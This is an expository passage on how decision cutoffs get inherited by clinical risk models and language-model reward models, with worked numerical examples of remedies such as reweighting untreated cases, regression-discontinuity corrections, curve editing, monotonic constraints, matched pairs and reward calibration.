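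The balance between these arguments depends partly on how consistent people are without a rule. If the doctors in the example used their own judgement, and their cutoffs averaged the correct 88 with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected number of excess deaths would be $0.1\sigma^2$. The rule at 90, with its 0.4 excess deaths, does better than judgement if $\sigma$ is above 2, while the rule at 100 does better only if $\sigma$ is above 12. This calculation favours rules because it ignores anything doctors notice about a patient that the blood test misses.

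Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. The second choice matters here because the worst errors of a cutoff at age 80 come from its simplicity. A hospital could set in advance a rule that combines age, frailty and test results, and staff would find it just as predictable if a computer did the calculation. Prediction models make such rules easy to apply, which weakens the case for cutoffs on a single number.

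### Obeying a cutoff without learning it

The arguments for bright lines are about actions and don't require an estimate of risk or quality to jump at the line as well. Wynants and colleagues recommend keeping the estimate continuous and treating the choice of threshold as a separate task. If a hospital needs risk groups, it should form them from the model's output rather than by dividing inputs such as age into categories.

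In the blood-test example, a system would report an untreated risk of 19.8% for a patient at 99 and 20% for a patient at 100, and a separate written rule would offer treatment only to the second. The hospital would have a clear cutoff for treatment, and anyone using the estimate for another purpose, such as advising the patient, would have a number that the cutoff hadn't distorted.

The separation also makes the rule easier to change. When the British authorities lowered the statin threshold from 20 to 10, a hospital with a separate rule only had to edit one number. A model that had learned the old cutoff would have kept its jump at 20 until someone retrained it on newer records.

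The same distinction applies to language models. An assistant in the United States should refuse to help a 20-year-old buy alcohol and may help the same person a day after their 21st birthday, but its estimate of how much a drink would harm them should hardly change. For answer length, whether a cutoff is justified depends on the user's request. If the user asked for at most 300 words, a reward model should give a 301-word answer a lower score because it breaks the instruction. If the user set no limit, the reward should change smoothly with length. An auditor can check this by varying the answer length with and without the limit in the prompt. A jump at 300 words in both cases would suggest that the reward model treats a rule for some requests as a general standard of quality.

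The drawback of a smooth estimate is that it shows patients how narrowly they missed the cutoff, which encourages the pleading that the cutoff was supposed to prevent. But it also shows doctors which refusals deserve a second look.

### Who should decide

No dataset contains the right threshold, because the answer depends on how much people mind each kind of error. Wynants and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, and estimate it at 95 when doctors miss a cancer, 15 when they catch one, and 5 when they operate on a benign tumour. Catching a cancer is therefore worth 95 − 15 = 80, and the earlier treatment-threshold formula puts the threshold for surgery at

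$$\frac{5}{5 + 80} \approx 6\%$$

A threshold of about 6% means accepting 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found. A more cautious patient might accept 99, which lowers the threshold to 1% with no change in the medical evidence. Where waiting lists are long, unnecessary operations also delay other people's treatment. If the harm assigned to each unnecessary operation were doubled to 10 to reflect this, the threshold would rise to about 11%. An analyst who picks the threshold with the fewest misclassifications has also made a value judgement, that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation.

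Wynants and colleagues say that doctors' valuations tend to differ from patients', and that the patients' matter more. This seems right when a decision affects mainly one person. When the decision uses beds or money that others need, someone has to represent their interests too, and individual patients are badly placed to do that. Legislators set legal thresholds, and developers have to build systems that comply with them even if they disagree.

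A rater's private rule has no comparable authority. The developer did not choose it, users did not ask for it, and the rater may not know it exists. The sensible default is to treat such a jump as unjustified until someone gives a reason for it. Surgeons and raters should have the chance to give one, since they may know something missing from the records, but they should not be the only judges of their own habits.

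Official thresholds need scrutiny as well. Wynants and colleagues describe how American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease in 2013, and a government-backed panel then set a higher one. They cite later analyses of harms and benefits that found even the current threshold too low. An auditor who traces a model's jump to a guideline should therefore record the guideline and its year.

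## Correcting the data or the model

Once an audit finds a jump that deserves removal, a developer can correct the training data, the finished model or the reward that trains another model. Removing the jump is not always enough, because a smooth curve can still be far below the risk patients would face without treatment. Researchers have tried only two of the remedies below on real or simulated cutoffs: editing risk curves, and using discovered discontinuities to correct estimates of treatment effects. They have tested some of the others only on different kinds of bias, and the rest have no published test.

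### Learning from untreated cases

The most direct remedy for decision dependency is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. Let $X$ be what the records show about a case before the decision, $T$ be 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated ones, and $Y(0)$ be the outcome a person would have without treatment. Zhang and Coston give two formulas for the expected value of $Y(0)$:

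$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, T = 0]$$

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[T=0]}{p_0(X)}\,Y \;\middle|\; X\right]$$

$p_0(X)$ is the probability that a case with characteristics $X$ goes untreated. Both formulas use only untreated cases. The upper one fits a model to them, and the lower one gives each a weight of $1/p_0(X)$ so that it also represents similar people who were treated. In the blood-test example, doctors leave 70% of patients untreated just below the cutoff and 20% just above it. The lower formula therefore gives each untreated patient a weight of 1.43 below the cutoff and 5 above it. Either formula gives the true untreated risk of 20% on both sides.

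Both formulas require that treated and untreated cases with the same $X$ be comparable. They also require overlap, meaning $p_0(X)$ must be above zero wherever the model will make predictions.

Weights help most when the finished model will use fewer inputs than the doctors did. In the earlier variant, half of the patients are severe cases, with a 30% risk of death if untreated, and half are mild cases, with a 10% risk. Suppose the records now include severity, but the developer wants a model that uses only the blood value. Below the cutoff, doctors treat three in five severe patients and no mild ones. Giving each untreated severe patient a weight of 2.5 and each mild patient a weight of 1 raises the death rate among untreated patients from 15.7% to the correct 20%. Above the cutoff, doctors treat every severe patient, so there are no untreated severe patients to weight and the rate stays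 at 10%.

A strictly followed cutoff eliminates overlap for everyone on one side of it. If doctors treat nobody below 100 and everybody above, $p_0$ drops from 1 to 0 at the cutoff and the weights above it are infinite. The teaching notebook *Regression Discontinuity Design* compares such a threshold to a switch between two curves, where we see untreated outcomes on one side and treated outcomes on the other, but never both at the same value. A model trained on the untreated patients can only extrapolate above 100. In this example, a straight line would happen to be right, reaching 24% at a value of 120, while a boosted-tree model would extend its last step and predict about 20%. The hospital could not tell from its records which prediction is right.

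Cutoffs that are almost strict are little better. If doctors treat 98% of 2,000 patients just above the cutoff, 40 remain untreated, and the standard error of their death rate is about 6 percentage points. Those 40 are also the most likely to be unusual, perhaps because they refused treatment or were too frail for it.

Getting more overlap between treated and untreated patients requires other data, such as records from hospitals with different cutoffs. If one hospital treats above 90 and another above 110, patients between those values are treated only at the first. Comparing them works only if the hospitals' patients are otherwise similar. Randomising treatment near the cutoff, as in the tie-breaker design, also creates overlap there.

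These formulas are not hard to program. When Zhang and Coston specified the target, the assumption and the procedure in their prompts, 99% to 100% of the code written by language models applied an accepted method. But the researchers assessed the code and explanations without running the code, so this result is not evidence that the method removes an inherited threshold from real records.

### Using discontinuities to correct other estimates

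Another way to recover untreated risk is to estimate the treatment effect at the cutoff and then undo it. If $m(x)$ is the recorded risk, $p(x)$ the treatment probability and $\hat\tau$ the fuzzy estimate of the effect, then

$$\hat r_0(x) = m(x) - p(x)\,\hat\tau$$

With an effect of −8 percentage points, this gives 17.6 + 0.30 × 8 = 20% just below the cutoff and 13.6 + 0.80 × 8 = 20% just above it. When severity is hidden, the estimated effect is −7.2 points and the corrected risk is 18.6% on both sides. That is below the true 20%, but much closer to it than the 15.7% and 10% from training only on untreated patients.

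However, the formula always makes the two sides meet, because $\hat\tau$ is defined as the effect that explains the jump. An auditor therefore can't treat the jump's disappearance as evidence that the correction is accurate. The correction also becomes less accurate away from the cutoff if the treatment effect varies.

Jakubowski and colleagues call a fuzzy estimate "doubly-local" because it applies only at the cutoff, and only to people whose treatment changed there. An observational estimate, which compares treated and untreated people with similar records, covers everyone but may be biased. Their method searches for discontinuities automatically, combines evidence from several of them with an observational estimate, and extrapolates to cases away from the cutoffs.

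A simplified, invented example shows how several discontinuities help correct an observational estimate. Suppose the observational estimate of a treatment's effect is +2 points at one cutoff and +1 at another, while regression discontinuity gives −7 and −8 respectively. The observational estimate is nine points too high at both cutoffs. If it is +3 points for patients between the cutoffs, subtracting the same bias gives −6. This works only if the bias changes predictably from one cutoff to the next, which cannot be checked with a single discontinuity.

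On two synthetic datasets, the method performed better than the observational estimate alone, direct extrapolation from the discontinuities, and existing ways of combining several estimates. Jakubowski and colleagues also used it to estimate how a treatment effect varied by location in an economic development problem. These tests cover only treatment effects, which a developer would still need to convert into untreated risks. Any false discontinuity found in the search would also distort the correction.

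*A Global Regression Discontinuity Design*, which studies policies that make pupils repeat a school year, develops a related approach that can start from an observational study and use the discontinuity to adjust for bias. To extrapolate, it assumes that the process selecting people for treatment does not vary away from the cutoff. In the hospital example, doctors would have to favour severe cases in the same way at a blood value of 80 as at 100, which is doubtful if they pay closer attention to borderline patients.

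### Editing a risk curve

A developer with an interpretable model can change its curve directly, without retraining. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program for editing GAMs by hand. The user selects part of a curve and can replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the level at either end, or force it to rise or fall steadily. The program shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects.

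The program uses isotonic regression to adjust a curve so that it never falls. It finds neighbouring values in the wrong order, replaces them with their weighted average, and repeats until no value is lower than the one before it. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that, of all curves that never fall, the result has the smallest squared difference from the original.

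Wang and colleagues tried the program on the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk rose by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. They replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line so that patients slightly younger than 87 would not miss care. In a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, predicted risk dipped for children with a temperature of 103–104°F. They flattened the dip because they suspected it was an effect of treatment. Both edits targeted suspected cutoffs, but nobody established what had caused either feature, and they did not measure whether the new curves were closer to risk without treatment.

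The blood-test example shows how inaccurate such edits can be. The values in the table are for patients assumed to be spread evenly between 80 and 120. One column shows the results of replacing the recorded curve between 90 and 110 with a straight line, and the next shows the results of isotonic regression. The last column shows the results of adding back the treatment effect measured at the cutoff, for comparison.

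| Blood test | Untreated risk | Recorded risk | Straight line from 90 to 110 | Forced to rise | Effect added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| 90 | 18% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 20% | 17.6% just below, 13.6% just above | 15.4% | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| 110 | 22% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| 120 | 24% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

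Both edits remove the jump, but neither recovers untreated risk. A patient at 110 would have a 22% risk without treatment, whereas the edited curves give 15.0% or 15.5%. The straight line also slopes downwards, so predicted risk still falls as patients get sicker.

The edits make the estimates less accurate for some patients. Just below the cutoff, where the fewest patients had treatment, the recorded 17.6% was the curve's closest point to the true 20%, and smoothing lowers it to about 15.5%. Flattening the curve, as Wang and colleagues did with some suspicious dips, avoids this by holding it at 17.6% above 100, but the estimate for the patient at 120 is still more than six points too low.

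Requiring the curve to rise doesn't remove an upward jump. If mortality steps up at age 80 because fewer older patients have surgery, the curve already rises, so isotonic regression leaves it unchanged. The requirement also doesn't suit measurements with a healthy middle range, such as sodium, unless the editor applies it separately above and below that range.

Accuracy gives little guidance on whether an edit to a model is good. Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for pneumonia patients aged over 100, and accuracy across all validation patients fell by only 0.0004. Among the 28 patients the edit affected, it turned two correct predictions into false alarms. Even a good edit can lower accuracy, because the validation patients had the same treatment as the training patients.

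This leaves a lot to the editor's judgement. When seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model, they disagreed about how to handle its lower predicted chance of repayment for applicants with very little debt. Two raised those applicants' scores, one of them so as not to "punish people with no debt". Another wanted to ask finance experts first. For the sepsis model, the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, but Wang and colleagues point out that the opposite preference may be right in prostate-cancer screening.

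Curve editing has also reduced a bias that didn't involve a cutoff. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that a model detected previous heart attacks less often in women than in men. Repairing its curves and equalising the baseline scores reduced the gap from about 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Using a different decision threshold for each sex, or reweighting the training data, did about as well.

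### Constraining the model during training

A developer can also require a model's predictions to rise with an input during training. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, using data from 435 patients in a British bladder-cancer trial. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with the least advanced tumour stage, 28.4% of those with the next stage and 18.8% of those with the most advanced. Abbas and colleagues think patients with worse disease probably had stronger treatment, but they could not fully separate the effects of treatment from those of severity.

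They checked the model with a test much like a sweep, changing one characteristic of each patient to the next-worse value and recording whether the predicted risk fell. For tumour stage, it fell in 74.3% of cases. They then retrained the model so that worsening any of seven characteristics, including stage, could never lower the predicted risk. This eliminated every reversal by design, and the AUROC hardly changed (0.723 with the constraints, 0.718 without).

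But the model did not learn from the constraints that advanced tumours are more dangerous. Stage fell to 17th of 18 inputs in importance, and the model recovered its accuracy from the unconstrained inputs. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" such features. Where recorded risk falls but the constraint forbids predicted risk from falling, the closest permitted curve is flat. With stage as the only input, that curve would give every patient the overall recurrence rate of 35.2%. Predicted risk for patients with advanced tumours would rise from 28.4% or 18.8%, but would still be below the 45.1% recorded for the mildest stage.

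They argue that a model without a stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect in clinics that assign treatment differently. This is plausible, but they did not test it in such clinics. When they held out parts of the trial by location, the constrained and unconstrained models had the same pooled AUROC of 0.721, so the constraint made no difference on this measure.

Someone also has to choose the right direction for each input. In credit data, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) deliberately imposed constraints in the wrong direction and found that they reduced accuracy much more than correct ones. Using accuracy loss to test direction would be risky in hospital records, because if treatment has reversed the relationship between severity and recorded risk, the medically wrong constraint will fit the records better.

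### New ratings and matched pairs

For preference data, the closest equivalent to collecting better outcomes is collecting better ratings. Suppose again that raters mark down answers over 300 words. The developer could ask new raters to compare pairs of answers near 300 words without showing them a word count or the old length instruction. For a cutoff on sources, the interface could collapse the source list so that raters see the claims but not the number of sources. Where hiding the number is impractical, the developer could make versions of each answer that differ in that number and show each rater one at random, so that the number is no longer correlated with quality.

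Hiding the number works only if raters react to the number itself and not to something they can still see. It can also remove useful information, since raters who can't see the sources can't notice if one is fake.

Comparisons add another problem, because the step affects every pair with one answer on each side of 300 words, even a pair of 150 and 600 words. If the developer re-rates only the pairs with both answers near 300 words, the more distant pairs still favour the shorter answer, and a flexible reward model can fit both the old and new ratings by turning the step into a slope. New ratings near the cutoff may therefore be more useful for measuring the step than for replacing the old ratings.

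Adding matched pairs to the training set is a more direct correction. The developer edits a 310-word answer down to 290 words without changing its content, and adds the two versions to the data as equally good. In the invented dataset, when two equally good answers fall on opposite sides of the 300-word cutoff, the shorter one wins 73% of comparisons, which gives a reward step of about one point. The table shows how the step shrinks as ties are added, assuming that only these comparisons and the ties determine it. The last column is the factor by which ideal reward training multiplies the odds of staying under 300 words, with $\beta = 0.1$.

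| Added ties per original comparison | Shorter answer's share of wins | Reward step | Effect on the policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.99 | about 21,000 |
| 1 | 61.5% | 0.47 | about 110 |
| 9 | 52.3% | 0.09 | about 2.5 |

Even with nine matched pairs for every biased comparison, the bias still has a noticeable effect after reinforcement learning. Adding matched pairs would work better if the biased comparisons were also removed or re-rated. Editing can also introduce faults, such as an awkward cut that actually makes the shorter version worse.

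Work on other biases suggests the general approach is practical. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Park and others that identified six biases in models used as judges, then had language models generate data to train against them. Nobody appears to have published a test that applies matched pairs, or ratings with the number hidden, to a cutoff.

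### Subtracting the step from the reward

If the developer knows where the cutoff is, the reward model can include it explicitly. The earlier step-reward formula already has a term for this, the step $\delta$ at three sources. The developer fits the whole formula to the raters' choices, then leaves out the step when scoring:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[n \ge 3]$$

In practice, a neural network estimates the answer's other qualities, and it can also count sources. Training may therefore split the step between the network and $\delta$, in which case removing $\delta$ would remove only part of the step. It is safer to estimate $\delta$ from matched pairs first, then hold it fixed while training the network.

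Errors in $\delta$ matter because reinforcement learning amplifies them. In the earlier example, the estimate was 0.63, with an interval from about 0.34 to 0.91. If the true step is 0.34, subtracting 0.63 creates a penalty of 0.29 for answers with at least three sources. At $\beta = 0.1$, that penalty multiplies the odds of giving fewer than three sources by about 18, so the correction would produce an opposite cutoff.

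In a related design by Chen and others, which Huang and colleagues describe, a reward model has separate outputs for length and quality, so the developer can use only the quality output. The design was meant to address a general preference about length, not a sudden change at a particular length.

Huang and colleagues' own method needs no retraining. They assume that a biased reward is the sum of a true reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on a measurable characteristic $c$, such as length:

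$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

One method estimates length bias in rewards by using local regression on a set of scored answers to predict the reward at each length from answers of similar length. Subtracting this prediction from the original reward gives the corrected reward. Adjusting about 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

The method was tested on 33 reward models with RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average, though a few models got worse, by about one point at most. Training language models on the corrected rewards raised their length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 points for a Gemma model. The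 method also helped with a bias towards headings, lists and bold text.

The method should fail on a cutoff, however, because it assumes that the bias varies slowly. Suppose the reward is one point lower above 300 words and length has no other effect. With answers spread evenly over all lengths, average the rewards within 100 words of each length and subtract the result:

| Words | Original reward | Local average | Corrected reward |
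|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 299 | 0 | about −0.5 | about +0.5 |
| 301 | −1 | about −0.5 | about −0.5 |
| 350 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 400 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average barely changes between 299 and 301 words, so subtracting it leaves almost the whole jump in place. The subtraction also creates a peak just under 300 words. Reinforcement learning would then push answers towards that length, even though the correction removed the penalty for answers of 400 words or more. Subtracting a fitted line instead has the same problem, because the line also runs smoothly through the cutoff.

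The obvious but untested repair is to fit separate curves below and above 300 words, as in regression discontinuity, and subtract only the gap between them at that point. This also relaxes another of Huang and colleagues' assumptions, that average true quality is the same at every length. Longer answers could be better overall, as long as quality did not jump at exactly 300 words.

### Coarser rewards

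The remedies described so far require the developer to know which number causes the jump. Viswanathan and colleagues propose a treatment for oversensitivity that doesn't. It scores each answer several times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal connections. If the scores vary a lot, small differences between answers probably mean little. The method then groups answers whose rewards are likely to be within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of each other and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward.

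The researchers tested grouping on four reward models. For one model, it raised the share of equally good pairs with similar scores from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered the share of good answers ranked clearly above bad ones from 97.0% to 82.6%. For another, the first share rose from 42.4% to 52.5% and the second fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. The better choice depends on how the rewards affect training, so the researchers also trained language models with them.

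Grouped rewards reduced excessive hedging in the experiment where raters' preferences partly favoured hedging words. Training on grouped rewards was better than training on ordinary reward models by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and never significantly worse. In two settings, both on a mathematics test, grouping did not prevent models from answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues used one base model and one training algorithm, and did not plant a cutoff.

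Whether grouping would remove a cutoff depends on how quality is distributed. If answers fall into clear classes with rewards around 0, 3 and 6, a step of 0.63 is much smaller than the gaps, and answers on either side of the cutoff should end up in the same group. But if quality varies continuously, some answers will be close to a boundary. If rewards are rounded down to whole points, for example, a step of 0.63 leaves 37% of answers where they were and lowers the other 63% by a full point, so the average drop is still 0.63.

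### Rerouting through correlated inputs

A model can reproduce a cutoff through other inputs after a developer removes it from one. Suppose a hospital's risk model has a two-point jump at age 80, and the developer retrains it with a smooth age curve. The hospital assesses frailty in 90% of patients just over 80 but 10% of those just under. If the retrained model adds 2.5 points of risk for having an assessment on file, average predicted risk still jumps by 0.80 × 2.5 = 2 points at age 80.

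InterpretML is the software behind the explainable boosting machine. Its developers report in *Monotone models*, on GitHub, that when they forced curves to rise during training, models tended to offset the constraint through correlated inputs. They suggest that editing the finished model might be better. Abbas and colleagues guarded against the same problem by leaving out combined measures that contained tumour stage.

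Deleting the suspicious input before training can also cause rerouting, because the model then fits the jump using the remaining inputs. If the input is kept during training, it can absorb the jump, which is then removed afterwards. This leaves less for the other inputs to pick up, which is a good reason to fit an explicit step term or edit the finished curves. Closely related inputs may still share the effect from the start, so the safeguard is incomplete.

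A sweep that changes only the patient's age can miss rerouting, because the retrained model's prediction changes smoothly and the model appears fixed. A plot of average predictions for real patients against age would still show the jump, so an auditor needs both tests after a correction. If only the plot shows a jump, the next step is to look for other inputs that change at the same age.

A reward model can encode a threshold indirectly in even more ways, because a text has so many features. For example, answers over 300 words may be more likely to contain a closing summary or a fifth bullet point. If the model has learned to penalize those features, subtracting a step in the reward at 300 words does not remove that penalty.

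### Repeating the audit

New records are necessary because a corrected model changes the decisions that produce the next dataset. If a hospital starts treating everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, a model retrained on the outcomes can inherit a cutoff that the previous model created.

For a reward model, the developer also has to test the language model trained on it. An audit of 500 edited answers could easily miss a reward step of less than 0.08, but at $\beta = 0.1$, a step of 0.08 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.2. If answers of 290 to 310 words were evenly split around 300 before training, about 69% of them would fall on the favoured side afterwards.

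That imbalance is easy to detect. With 200 answers in this range, it would be more than five standard errors from an even split. The developer should leave out prompts that set a word limit and compare the remaining answers' lengths with those the model produced for the same prompts before reward training, because the lengths may already have been uneven then.
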